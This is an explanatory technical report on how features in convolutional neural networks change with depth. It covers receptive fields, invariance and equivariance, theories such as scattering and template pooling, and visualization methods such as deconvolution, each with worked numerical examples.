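# How features change with depth in convolutional networks: from local patterns to abstract, invariant representations

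## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A convolutional neural network is a program, built in layers, that recognises patterns in data laid out on a grid, such as the pixels of a photograph or the time and frequency cells of a sound recording. The design dates from the 1980s and became the standard tool of computer vision in the 2010s, though newer architectures such as the transformer have since displaced it in some uses. According to the usual account of how it works, early layers respond to small, simple patterns such as edges and spots of colour. Later layers respond to larger and more abstract patterns, such as faces or wheels, and keep responding when the face or wheel moves, turns or changes size. Part of this account follows from the arithmetic each layer performs, and the rest has to be tested by experiment.

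### From pixels to a label

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. A sound often enters as a spectrogram, a picture with time on one axis and frequency on the other. The first layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights. To apply a filter, the network multiplies each weight by the input number at the matching place in one patch, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and records the sum. It then moves the filter along and repeats the sum at the next position. For a single input grid x, the response at position (i, j) is

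y(i, j) = bias + Σ w(a, c) × x(s·i + a, s·j + c),

where the sum runs over the cells (a, c) of the filter and s is the stride, the step between neighbouring positions.

A 3×3 filter with the weights −1, 0, +1 in every row detects vertical edges with the bright side on the right. On a patch of uniform brightness, the products cancel and the response is 0. On a patch whose left column is dark (0) and whose right column is bright (1), the response is 3, and with dark and bright swapped it is −3. On a spectrogram, the same filter would detect the sudden start of a sound, and the filter turned by 90 degrees would detect the border of a steady tone.

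A filter uses the same weights at every position, so a 7×7 filter over three colour grids needs only 147 weights and a bias, however large the image. The grid of responses from one filter is called a feature map. A layer with 96 filters produces 96 feature maps, and the next layer takes all of them as input. Here, a "unit" is one of these output channels, either at one position or over the whole map. A "feature" is the input pattern that a unit, or a direction in a layer's space of responses, responds to.

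Two further operations usually follow. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces every negative response with zero, so the −3 above becomes 0. Without some nonlinear step, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear filter. Pooling then replaces neighbouring responses with their maximum or average, which removes the effect of some shifts but not others. For example, if a row of responses is 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0 and the network keeps the maximum of each successive pair, the result is 0, 5, 0. The result stays the same if the 5 moves one place to the right, but becomes 0, 0, 5 if it moves two places.

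For example, the network in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) takes a 224×224 colour image as input. The first layer applies ninety-six 7×7 filters with stride 2, then a ReLU, then max pooling over 3×3 windows with stride 2, which leaves 96 feature maps of 55×55. After five layers of this general kind, 256 maps of 6×6 remain. Fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit below, turn those 9,216 numbers into one score per class, and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The filters are learned in training, which starts from random or near-zero weights and gradually adjusts them to reduce the classification error on labelled images (1.3 million in this case).

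### How much of the input a unit covers

The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input that can affect its response. Two numbers per layer are enough to find its width. Let k_l be the width of the filter or pooling window at layer l and s_l its stride. Let r_l be the receptive field's width in input pixels, and j_l the distance in input pixels between neighbouring units. Starting from r_0 = 1 and j_0 = 1,

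r_l = r_(l−1) + (k_l − 1) × j_(l−1), and j_l = j_(l−1) × s_l.

A 7×7 filter with stride 2 gives r = 1 + 6 × 1 = 7 and j = 2. Pooling over 3×3 windows with stride 2 adds two more steps of 2 pixels each, so r = 7 + 2 × 2 = 11 and j = 4. Suppose the network goes on with a 5×5 filter of stride 2, another pooling step, three 3×3 filters of stride 1 and a last pooling step:

| Layer | Window k | Stride s | Receptive field r | Spacing j |
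|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Pooling 1 | 3 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| Convolution 2 | 5 | 2 | 27 | 8 |
| Pooling 2 | 3 | 2 | 43 | 16 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 | 1 | 75 | 16 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 | 1 | 107 | 16 |
| Convolution 5 | 3 | 1 | 139 | 16 |
| Pooling 3 | 3 | 2 | 171 | 32 |

Most of the growth comes from stride. A 3×3 filter applied directly to the image would add 2 pixels to the width, but the same filter at convolution 3 adds 32. The ReLU counts as a window of width 1, so it adds nothing.

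Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, solved the recursion in closed form, extended it to networks with several parallel paths, and tabulated the results for well-known designs of the time. Receptive fields in the final feature map were 195 pixels wide in AlexNet, 212 in VGG-16, 483 in ResNet-50 and 3,039 in Inception-ResNet-v2. The last two are wider than the images these networks usually process. Once a receptive field covers the whole image, widening it adds nothing new from the image, so any further change in the features of later layers must have another cause.

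The calculation gives an upper limit. Pixels near the centre of a receptive field reach the unit by many routes through the layers, and pixels at the edge by very few. With ten layers of filters two cells wide, all weights equal to one, the central pixel has 252 routes to the output and each end pixel has one. These counts are binomial coefficients, which approach a bell curve as layers are added. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) defines the effective receptive field as the set of pixels whose small changes have a non-negligible effect on the unit. For n layers of uniform filters of width k and stride 1, the paper shows that the bell curve has standard deviation √(n(k² − 1)/12). Twenty layers of width 3 have a theoretical receptive field of 41 pixels but a standard deviation of about 3.7, so a span of two standard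 deviations either way covers only about 15 pixels. With eighty layers, the theoretical receptive field is 161 pixels and the same span covers about 29. The effective region grows only with the square root of depth, so its share of the theoretical region falls as layers are added.

That derivation assumes linear layers with simple weights, but Luo and colleagues found roughly the same shape in simulations with random weights and ReLUs. They also found that strided layers widen the effective region considerably, shortcut connections between layers narrow it, and training enlarges it. *The Receptive Field as a Regularizer in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that effective receptive fields also differ vastly between architectures in networks that classify recordings of acoustic scenes.

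### Three claims in one picture

In slides for a talk, LeCun (2009) listed the stages of vision in order, from pixels through edges, textons (elements of texture), parts and objects to scenes, and added that representations are "increasingly invariant as we go up the layers". This description contains three claims.

1. Features cover more of the input with depth.
2. Features become more abstract with depth.
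3. Features become more invariant with depth.

The recursion above establishes the first for theoretical receptive fields, since r_l never shrinks from one layer to the next. It can't establish the other two, because they depend on the weights. For example, a deep stack of averaging filters can have arbitrarily wide receptive fields but only blurs its input.

Abstraction is how closely a feature tracks categories such as objects and their parts, rather than pixel-level properties such as colour and edge direction. No single formula defines it. Researchers have to supply the categories from outside the network, by labelling images or asking people, and the measured abstraction can depend on which categories they choose.

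Abstraction and invariance also don't have to occur together. The average brightness of a picture stays the same when the picture is turned upside down, so a unit that computes it is invariant to that change but not at all abstract. Another unit could respond to a dog's face only when the face is upright and in the exact centre of the frame. That unit detects an object part, which is an abstract feature, but it stops responding if the dog moves slightly. Evidence that late units respond most strongly to faces is therefore weak evidence about invariance, and measuring invariance does not show what the units detect.

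### Invariance, equivariance and selectivity

Write φ(x) for the list of responses that a layer gives to input x, and gx for the input after a transformation g, such as a shift by ten pixels or a rotation by 90 degrees. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, define equivariance by the condition

φ(gx) ≈ M_g φ(x) for every input x,

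where M_g is a map that depends on the transformation and not on the image. Anyone who knows M_g can predict the new responses from the old ones without running the network again. Invariance is the special case in which M_g changes nothing:

φ(gx) = φ(x) for every input x.

Lenc and Vedaldi add the condition that M_g should be simple, for example linear. Without this condition, an M_g would exist for any invertible φ, because one could reconstruct the image from the responses, transform it and run the network again. Equivariance of that kind would give no information about how the layer is organised.

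Convolution is equivariant to shifts, meaning that when the image shifts, the feature map shifts with it, apart from effects at the borders and from sampling with a stride greater than 1. After the first pooling layer in the table, neighbouring units are 4 pixels apart, so a shift of 4 pixels moves the map by exactly one place, while a shift of 1 pixel can produce values that weren't in the original map. With stride 1 and no border effects, taking the maximum over a whole feature map turns equivariance into invariance, because the peak moves but its height stays the same. Taking the maximum also discards the peak's position.

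*What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) distinguishes two ways that training can produce equivariance to rotations and other changes that convolution does not handle by design. Single features may become invariant, as a detector of round spots is to rotation. Alternatively, a group of features may exchange responses, as detectors of vertical and horizontal edges do after a quarter turn. Each edge detector would score badly on a test of rotation invariance, even though the pair's responses change predictably with the rotation. The paper scores the invariance of each feature and averages the scores over the layer.

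A layer's invariance also depends on which input it is measured against. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) distinguishes a layer's invariance with respect to the network's original input from its invariance with respect to the layer's immediate input. A late layer can respond almost identically to an image and its rotated copy without removing any of the effect of rotation itself, because earlier layers have already removed most of the difference. The claim that features become more invariant with depth concerns the original input.

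All of this would be easy to satisfy with a useless network. A unit with u(x) = 3 for every image obeys u(gx) = u(x) for every transformation anyone could name. It is perfectly invariant, and it cannot tell a dog from a blank wall. What rules it out is selectivity: a strong response to some inputs and a weak one to most others. One way to write this is to choose a threshold t for a strong response and require that

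P[u(x) > t] be small but greater than zero

over natural inputs x. For the constant unit this probability is 1 if t lies below 3 and 0 otherwise, so it fails at every threshold. A measure of invariance can also build the safeguard in, by comparing the effect of a transformation with the ordinary difference between two unrelated images x and x′:

error = E[(u(gx) − u(x))²] / E[(u(x) − u(x′))²],

where E stands for the average over images. A useful invariant unit scores near 0, and a unit for which the transformed copy might as well be another picture scores about 1. The constant unit gives 0/0, which is no score at all.

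### Exact and approximate invariance

In one sense the third claim needs no experiment. In a feedforward network each layer computes its responses only from the layer before, h_l(x) = f_l(h_(l−1)(x)). Suppose two inputs x and y produce identical responses at layer l. Then

h_(l+1)(x) = f_(l+1)(h_l(x)) = f_(l+1)(h_l(y)) = h_(l+1)(y),

and the same step repeats up to the output. Two inputs that merge at one layer stay merged. Setting y = gx shows that a layer's exact invariance to g passes to every later layer. It can grow with depth, because a ReLU erases differences among negative values and max pooling erases everything below the maximum, but it can never shrink.

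Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, relied on this argument for both image and sound networks. They synthesised model metamers, artificial inputs that produce nearly the same responses at a chosen layer as a natural image or sound, and expected a close match at that layer to carry through to the network's final decision. In networks with shortcut connections, they matched responses only at points where all branches come together, because a difference could otherwise bypass the matched layer and affect later ones. The guarantee holds for whole layers but not for single units, since one unit may be exactly invariant while its neighbours are not, and a unit in the next layer that takes input from those neighbours will be sensitive to the same changes they are.

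Real transformations seldom produce exactly equal responses. They produce close ones, and closeness carries no such guarantee. Suppose two units in one layer respond almost identically to an image and to its shifted copy, and a unit in the next layer computes ReLU(50 × (first − second)):

- Original image: responses (10.0, 10.0), next layer 50 × (10.0 − 10.0) = 0.
- Shifted image: responses (10.1, 9.9), next layer 50 × (10.1 − 9.9) = 10.

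A change of 1 per cent in each lower unit has switched the upper unit from off to strongly on. The subtraction makes the upper unit this sensitive, because it removes what the two responses have in common and leaves only the part that the shift disturbed. The factor of 50 enlarges the change, but a measure that divides by the ordinary spread of responses would cancel that factor. Training could produce such a unit wherever a small difference helps to separate two classes. Approximate invariance may therefore rise or fall from layer to layer, and only measurement on trained networks can show which. In an early measurement of this kind, Zeiler and Fergus found that small transformations disturbed the first layer of their network far more than the top one.

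### From the visual cortex to trained networks

This picture predates convolutional networks. In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) recorded from 303 cells in anaesthetised cats while shining patterns of light on a screen. They classed 233 of the cells as simple and 70 as complex. A simple cell fired for a slit or edge of light at one orientation and in one position, and a small change in either could stop the response. A complex cell also required a particular orientation, but the slit could fall almost anywhere within its receptive field, which was larger on average than a simple cell's. To explain this, Hubel and Wiesel tentatively proposed that several simple cells with the same preferred orientation and slightly staggered positions feed one complex cell, so an edge anywhere in the region excites at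 least one of them and, through it, the complex cell.

Hubel and Wiesel also found that each stage of the visual pathway up to the simple cells was more selective than the one before, but that complex cells were in one respect less selective than the simple cells thought to provide their input. The usual picture tends to obscure this difference. They described complex cells as responsive to "the abstraction which we call orientation", generalised over an area of the retina. "Abstraction" here means insensitivity to position, which is the third claim, and has nothing to do with objects.

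In *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980) turned the scheme into a working computer model. Layers of S-cells, named after simple cells, detected features with the same weights at every position, as a convolutional layer does. Layers of C-cells responded whenever at least one S-cell in a small neighbourhood responded strongly, which is close to max pooling. Fukushima stacked these pairs of layers until each cell in the last layer covered the entire input. He stated all three claims in one sentence about the cortex: cells at higher stages tend to respond to more complicated features, have larger receptive fields and are less sensitive to shifts in position. He conceded that some recordings contradicted the original hierarchy, including evidence of direct connections to complex cells that bypass the simple ones. The model also had a setting that made S-cells more selective, and Fukushima described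 its value as a compromise between distinguishing similar patterns and tolerating distortion.

The neocognitron learned without labels. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, kept its alternation of feature maps and averaging layers but trained all the weights on labelled digits from American zip codes, and reached a test error rate of 3.4 per cent. By the recursion above, the receptive fields in the network's four hidden layers are 5, 6, 14 and 16 pixels wide, so the last are as wide as the 16×16 square that each digit was scaled to fit. Le Cun and colleagues included the averaging layers because they reasoned that higher-level features need less precise positions, and that lowering the resolution would therefore make the network less sensitive to small shifts and distortions. They expected the later feature maps to extract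 features of "increasing complexity and abstraction". They also credited the network with "a certain level of shift invariance" because shifting the input shifts the feature map, a property this report calls equivariance.

The designers of both models set out to build in this invariance. Lenc and Vedaldi observed in 2014 that a given architecture may or may not achieve such an aim, and that very little work had been done to check.

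## What theory predicts about depth and invariance

Since about 2011, mathematicians have tried to work out what kind of invariance a stack of filters should produce. The four main lines of theory start from different assumptions and assign depth different roles, so they also make different predictions about trained networks.

### Scattering: averaging for invariance, depth for detail

The simplest way to make a response insensitive to position is to average it. If a layer averages over a window 32 pixels wide, a shift of one or two pixels changes little. But averaging also destroys detail, and an average over the whole image leaves only its mean brightness. Mallat (2011), in *Group Invariant Scattering*, designed a network with fixed filters, the scattering transform, that keeps the invariance and recovers most of the lost detail. Each layer does three things:

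1. It convolves its input with a family of wavelets, which are short wave packets of different scales and, for images, different orientations.
2. It takes the modulus (the magnitude) of each complex-valued response. This discards the phase, which records where in its cycle the wave is.
3. It averages the magnitudes over a window of width 2^J and outputs the result. It also passes the magnitudes, before averaging, to the next layer.

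With ψ for a wavelet, φ for the averaging window and ⋆ for convolution, the outputs of the first two layers are

S₁ = |x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ φ and S₂ = ||x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ ψ₂| ⋆ φ.

The modulus is essential. A wavelet's weights sum to zero, so its response swings evenly around zero and would average to nothing.

Mallat illustrates the mechanism with a sum of two cosines, which is easy to follow as sound. Take a tone of 1,000 hertz with amplitude 1, add one of 1,004 hertz with amplitude 0.5, and use a filter that passes both equally. The magnitude of the filter's response is ½|1 + 0.5e^(iθ)|, where θ completes four turns a second. It swings between 0.75 and 0.25, which a listener hears as a beat. Its average over one second is 0.53. Unfortunately, a single steady tone of amplitude 1.06 gives 0.53 as well. The second layer separates the two sounds, because a filter tuned to 4 hertz responds to the beat and the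 steady tone has none:

| Output, averaged over one second | Two tones | One steady tone |
|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 0 | 0 |
| Filter and modulus (layer 1) | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 4-hertz filter on the layer 1 magnitudes, then modulus (layer 2) | 0.12 | 0 |

Delaying the recording by half a millisecond reverses the sign of the first filter's response. The same delay moves the beat by only 1/500 of its cycle and leaves every number in the table unchanged.

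Real objects also bend and stretch. Let τ(u) be the distance by which a deformation moves the point u, and x_τ the deformed signal. Bruna and Mallat (2012), in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, give the main stability result in this form, leaving out a term that is negligible for smooth deformations:

‖S(x_τ) − S(x)‖ ≤ C · m · ‖x‖ · (2^(−J) · max|τ| + max|∇τ|).

Here m is the number of layers and C is a constant. The first term in the bracket is the largest displacement relative to the size of the averaging window. The second measures how much the displacement varies from place to place, and is zero for a pure shift and 0.01 for a stretch of 1 per cent. A small deformation therefore causes a small change in the output. Fourier magnitudes are also invariant to shifts, but they have no such bound. A 1 per cent stretch moves a 100-hertz component by 1 hertz and a 5,000-hertz component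 by 50 hertz, which is far enough that the higher component no longer overlaps its old position. Wavelets avoid this problem because their frequency bands widen in proportion to frequency.

The bound does not improve with depth, and the factor m loosens it. The window sets the same degree of invariance for every layer's output, and the later layers add selectivity. Bruna and Mallat measured how much they add, using photographs from the Caltech-101 collection. With the narrowest window, the plain average kept 95 per cent of the signal's energy (its sum of squares) and the first layer kept 5 per cent. With the widest, the plain average kept none, the first layer 73 per cent, the second 22 and the third under 4. The description therefore depends more on later layers when the designer widens the window to get more invariance, though three layers were enough here.

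A scattering filter takes input from one feature map, while a filter in a trained network combines all the maps in the layer below. Mallat (2016), in *Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks*, reports that scattering classifies handwritten digits, textures and very short clips of speech or music well, because members of those classes differ mostly by shifts, small deformations or random texture. When he reconstructed less regular images from their scattering outputs, patterns that matter for classification were missing. Mallat proposes that learned channel combinations extend the same principle from shifts to any change that does not alter the class. Each layer should shrink distances within a class but keep different classes separated by at least some margin. He presents this as a framework for analysing architectures and does not address how training would find the weights.

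Networks trained on photographs tend to learn first-layer filters that resemble Gabor functions, which are striped patches that fade towards the edges, much like wavelets. Leterme, Polisano and colleagues proved in *On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps* (2022) that max pooling over the responses of such filters approximates the modulus under certain conditions. The approximation is better for some frequencies and orientations than for others. In experiments with fixed wavelet filters, the outputs closer to the modulus were also more stable under shifts.

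To obtain invariance that grows with depth, one has to add pooling. Wiatowski and Bölcskei (2015), in *A Mathematical Theory of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction*, allowed almost any filters, including learned ones, and let layer n shrink its feature maps by a factor S_n. For a shift by t, they proved that the output Φ_n of layer n obeys

‖Φ_n(shifted x) − Φ_n(x)‖ ≤ 2πK · |t| · ‖x‖ / (S₁ · S₂ · … · S_n),

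where K is a constant that depends on the output filters. If every layer halves its maps, the bound after five layers is 1/32 of its value at the input. If no layer shrinks them, the features stay equivariant at any depth. Wiatowski and Bölcskei call this growth "vertical" invariance, in contrast to the "horizontal" invariance of scattering.

This result comes closest to proving the third claim, but it is weaker than it looks. The bound does not require selectivity, so a layer whose responses were all zero would satisfy it. The theorem excludes max pooling. It also treats stride as a smooth rescaling of a continuous signal, so it does not account for aliasing, the false patterns that coarse sampling creates. Equivariant features can still be insensitive to small shifts if they vary slowly across the map, as the outputs of a wide averaging filter do.

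### Pooling over transformed templates

Averaging over positions deals with shifts. Anselmi, Leibo and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Learning of Invariant Representations*, generalised Hubel and Wiesel's scheme of simple and complex cells to other transformations. Their method has two stages. In the first, the system watches some arbitrary objects, the templates, undergo a transformation, and stores every frame. In the second, it takes a new image I, computes its dot product with each stored frame and pools the results:

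μ(I) = (1/|G|) · Σ η(⟨I, g·t⟩),

where t is a template, the sum runs over all transformations g in the set G, |G| is their number, and η is a nonlinear function such as a threshold.

Consider a ring of four pixels, where G contains the four possible shifts, and take the template (1, 0, 2, 0).

- The image (3, 1, 0, 0) has dot products 3, 1, 6 and 2 with the four shifted templates.
- Its shifted copy (0, 3, 1, 0) has dot products 2, 3, 1 and 6.
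- A different image, (2, 2, 0, 0), has dot products 2, 2, 4 and 4.

Shifting the image only reorders the list, because the dot product of a shifted image with a template equals that of the original image with the template shifted the other way. Any pooling function that ignores order is therefore exactly invariant. The average is 3 for all three images, so it doesn't distinguish the third from the others, but the maximum does (4 against 6). Anselmi and colleagues use the whole histogram of dot products. They proved that the number of templates needs to grow only with the logarithm of N to distinguish N images.

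Because the system never needs to see the new object move, Anselmi and Poggio (2014), in *Representation Learning in Sensory Cortex*, expect an invariant representation to reduce the number of labelled examples that a classifier needs. They have a proof for shifts. If an object fills p × p pixels and can appear anywhere in a window of rp × rp, a linear classifier needs on the order of r²p² examples when working on raw pixels, and on the order of p² when working on an invariant representation. With r = 4, that is a sixteenfold reduction. For other kinds of variation, the evidence is an experiment with computer-generated cars and airplanes. They report that a simple nearest-neighbour classifier did well from one example per class when all the objects had the same position, size, lighting and viewpoint, but stayed at chance when these varied.

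The exact result requires the transformations to form a group, meaning that each can be undone and that applying any two in succession is equivalent to applying a single one from the set. Shifts, rotations in the image plane and changes of scale qualify, if we ignore anything that moves out of the frame. Turning a head does not, because a photograph of the left profile doesn't show the right ear, so no operation on the photograph can recover it. For such changes, the theory predicts only approximate invariance, and the templates must resemble the new object. Stored views of many turning heads can help with a new head but not with a chair. Anselmi and colleagues infer that the first layers should contain generic, Gabor-like templates and the last layers sharply tuned templates for particular object classes.

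This inference connects two otherwise largely unrelated claims. If it is right, late features become class-specific because invariance to viewpoint and expression requires class-specific features.

Anselmi and colleagues describe convolutional networks as a special case of their theory, but the match is partial. Sharing weights across positions gives a network shifted copies of each filter. Rotated copies, scaled copies and views in depth would have to come from training, and ordinary training doesn't store frames of moving objects. A more common method is data augmentation, in which the network sees transformed copies of each training image with the same label. Duan and Montúfar (2025), in *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, compared this with building the invariance into the architecture. They studied networks without nonlinearities, trained to minimise squared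 error on data augmented with every transformation in a finite cyclic group. The two methods have the same critical points (points where the gradient vanishes), and the only minimum is an invariant solution.

Their condition for invariance is W(I − g) = 0, where I is the identity matrix, g is the matrix of the basic transformation and W = W_L ⋯ W₁ is the product of all the weight matrices. This constrains only the product, not the individual matrices, so a network could stay fully sensitive to g until the last layer and cancel the effect there. Augmentation may guarantee an invariant output in this simple setting, but that is no reason to expect invariance to build up gradually from layer to layer.

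### Synonyms in hierarchical data

Much of the variation within a class does not come from shifts or rotations. A car is still a car after its wheels are replaced with a different design. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta and colleagues (2023) study artificial data, which they call the random hierarchy model. Replacements of this kind are the only variation within a class in these data.

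A generator turns each class label into a string of s high-level features, choosing at random among m permitted strings. It then replaces each of these features with a string of s features from the level below, again choosing among m permitted strings. After L rounds, the input consists of d = s^L symbols. Suppose one class can produce the string AB, that A becomes either pq or rr, and that B becomes either qp or pr. The inputs pqqp, rrqp, pqpr and rrpr all belong to the class. The pairs pq and rr are synonyms, and exchanging them never changes the label.

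A network can learn which pairs of symbols are synonyms from how often they occur with each class. The class influences a pair only through the feature the pair encodes, so the synonyms pq and rr occur equally often with any given class. With enough examples, these frequencies become distinguishable from sampling noise, and a layer that covers one pair at a time can learn to give pq and rr the same response. The same problem then remains for the next layer, with one fewer level.

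A rough calculation shows how many examples this takes. Let there be n classes and v possible features at each level. The rules are random, so the frequency with which a pair occurs in a given class departs from its average by a relative amount whose square is about v/m^(L−1). Each further level of rules between the class and the pair dilutes the signal by a factor of m. With P training examples, each of the mv possible pairs appears about P/(nmv) times per class at a given position, which gives a squared relative sampling error of nmv/P. The signal emerges from the noise when the two are equal:

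P ≈ n · m^L.

The higher levels need fewer examples than this, so the lowest level sets the requirement. The total number of possible inputs is far larger, n · m^((d−1)/(s−1)). For n = m = v = 8 and s = 2, the two numbers compare as follows:

| Levels L | Input length d | Examples needed, n · m^L | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | 281 trillion |

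The first number grows as a power of the input length (here, 8d³), and the second grows exponentially. A network with one hidden layer has no intermediate stage where it can merge synonyms and reuse the result, so its requirement should grow more like the second. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), a thesis that includes the work on this model, concludes that deep convolutional networks avoid exponential growth by building invariant representations.

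Unlike scattering, this theory concerns learned weights and attributes the advantage to depth itself. It assumes very simplified data, in which the parts have fixed positions, never overlap and follow random rules. How closely photographs resemble such data is an open question. The theory explains invariance to the exchange of parts, but not whether a late unit keeps responding when a face moves.

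### Discarding nuisance information

The most general argument makes no assumption about images at all. Naftali Tishby's information bottleneck describes a good representation z of an input x as one that keeps what x reveals about the label y and as little else as possible. In symbols, it minimises

I(x; z) − β · I(z; y),

where I, the mutual information, is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another, and β sets the balance. Tishby, and separately Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto, argued that good representations therefore discard nuisance detail, such as an object's position when only its identity matters.

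The step from compression to invariance takes one line. Let n now stand for a nuisance that affects the image but is statistically independent of the label. Everything z reveals about the label and the nuisance has to pass through x, so

I(z; n) ≤ I(x; z) − I(z; y).

Suppose z holds 10 bits about the image, of which 7 concern the label. It can then hold at most 3 bits about the nuisance. If training reduces the total towards 7, z has to become invariant to every nuisance, including ones that nobody has listed. A related inequality shows that information about a nuisance can never increase from layer to layer, whatever the weights are, just as two inputs that merge at one layer stay merged.

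It is hard to show that training compresses anything. Tishby and his colleagues reported that networks compress their inputs during training. Andrew Saxe and colleagues replied that the reported compression depends on the nonlinearity and on the method of estimating information. A single unit can illustrate their objection. The unit multiplies an input, spread evenly between −1 and 1, by a weight and then applies a nonlinearity. If we sort its responses into bins of width 0.5, the entropy of the binned responses, in bits, estimates how much information the responses carry about the input.

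| Nonlinearity | Weight 1 | Weight 10 |
|---|---|---|
| tanh (an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1) | 1.99 | 1.31 |
| ReLU | 0.81 | 3.02 |

Increasing the weight does not change what either unit loses. Whether the weight is small or large, the tanh unit loses nothing, because it never gives two inputs the same response, and the ReLU unit erases the negative half of its inputs. The tanh unit appears to compress as the weight grows because most of its responses move into the two outermost bins, and the ReLU unit appears to do the opposite because its responses spread over more bins. For a network without noise and with continuous responses, the true mutual information is typically infinite, so any finite figure reflects the chosen bins or added noise. Networks designed to be invertible are a further counterexample, since they keep all information about the input until the final classifier.

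This criticism does not affect the inequality, but the claim that ordinary training minimises I(x; z) remains unproven. The idea of compression is still used in a modified form. In *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) interpret convolutional networks, among others, as optimisation algorithms in which each layer is one step towards a shorter code for the data. They use lossy coding, which counts the bits needed to describe data to within a stated error, so the choice of precision is part of the definition. This interpretation shows what the layers could be doing, but it does not establish whether standard training makes them do it.

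### Predictions that experiments can check

If shrinking the feature maps produces the invariance, sensitivity to shifts should drop at pooling and strided layers and change little between them. Sensitivity to rotation and changes of scale should not drop in the same steps, except to the extent that a small rotation acts as a deformation. Researchers could also train a network without pooling or stride. If its filters learn to average over wide areas and its features tolerate shifts, at least some of the invariance must come from the data.

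The template theory predicts that the weights of a rotation-tolerant unit should connect it to several units that detect the same pattern at different angles. It also predicts that tolerance to changes of viewpoint should appear in late layers and hold for kinds of object that were common in training, but much less for unfamiliar ones.

The random hierarchy model is easiest to test on its own artificial data, because no list of synonyms exists for photographs. A network's sensitivity to exchanged synonyms and its test error should fall at about the same training set size, near n · m^L. Layers that cover only one pair should become insensitive to exchanges at the lowest level, and later layers to exchanges at higher levels.

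On the information-theoretic account, an object's position, size or angle should be harder to recover from later layers than from earlier ones, at least when the label doesn't depend on them. If a decoder fails to recover them, the result is ambiguous, because the layer may still hold the information in a form the decoder can't use. Success would be more informative, because if a decoder can recover the object's position from the last layers of an accurate classifier, that network reached its accuracy without discarding position.

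## Visualizing and labelling the features of each layer

First-layer filters are easy to inspect because their weights apply directly to pixels, so researchers can display them as small colour images. A fourth-layer filter has a separate grid of weights for each of several hundred feature maps in the layer below, and displaying those grids shows nothing recognisable. To find out what such a filter detects, researchers either produce images of what activates it or compare its responses with labels people have given to photographs.

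### Tracing a response back to the pixels

Zeiler and Fergus ran their network in reverse, a method they called deconvolution. They fed in an image, picked one response in one layer and set all the others in that layer to zero. Then they undid the layers one at a time, in three steps:

1. Unpool. Max pooling discards the position of each maximum, so the method records these positions, called switches, on the way up. On the way down, it puts each value back in its recorded place and fills the rest of the window with zeros.
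2. Rectify. It replaces negative values with zero, because the responses it is trying to reconstruct were never negative.
3. Filter with the transposed weights. Each value pastes a copy of its filter, multiplied by that value, onto the layer below, and overlapping copies add up.

For example, suppose a row of six pixels has the values 0, 0, 1, 5, 5, 5. The edge filter −1, 0, +1 gives the responses 1, 5, 4, 0, and max pooling over successive pairs keeps the 5 and the 4. To visualize the 5, we set the 4 to zero, unpool to 0, 5, 0, 0, and place the filter, multiplied by 5, over the three pixels that produced the 5. The result is 0, −5, 0, 5, 0, 0, a dark-to-bright edge in the same place as the edge in the image.

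Zeiler and Fergus visualized the nine strongest responses of each feature map they examined, using photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and showed the original image patches alongside. Layer 2 responded to corners and other combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 responded to textures, such as mesh, and to printed text. Layer 4 responded to more class-specific patterns, such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 responded to whole objects, including keyboards and dogs, in widely varying poses.

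They took the growing variety among the nine pictures as a sign of growing invariance. But the pictures show only cases where the unit responded strongly, not the poses in which it failed to respond. A test with transformed images can reveal those poses.

The projections sometimes revealed what a map was responding to when the image patches did not make it clear. The nine patches for one layer 5 map seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the map was responding to the grass in the background. As a check, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across several images. The activity of the strongest layer 5 map fell when the square covered the structure shown in its projection. But in a photograph of a car, the strongest layer 5 map responded to some lettering, while the classifier's decision depended most on a wheel, so a projection of the strongest feature may not explain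 the decision.

They also hid the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs and compared which responses rose and which fell. In layer 5, these changes differed less between dogs after hiding an eye or the nose (scores of 0.067 to 0.079) than after hiding random regions (0.107). This suggests that layer 5 represents corresponding parts of different dogs in similar ways, although five photographs are a very small sample. By layer 7, the gap between these scores had almost disappeared, perhaps because the upper layers distinguish between breeds.

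*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) showed that visualizing a unit with deconvolution is almost the same calculation as taking the gradient of its response, which measures how much each pixel affects that response. The two differ only at the ReLU. The gradient blocks the backward signal wherever the ReLU's input was negative in the forward pass, while deconvolution blocks it wherever the backward signal itself is negative.

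In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved that in networks with random weights, this difference, combined with max pooling, makes deconvolution approximately reconstruct the input image. A random filter that responds positively to a patch slightly resembles that patch. Max pooling's switches usually point to positive responses, so deconvolution mostly adds up such filters. Their random differences cancel in the sum, leaving something close to the patch.

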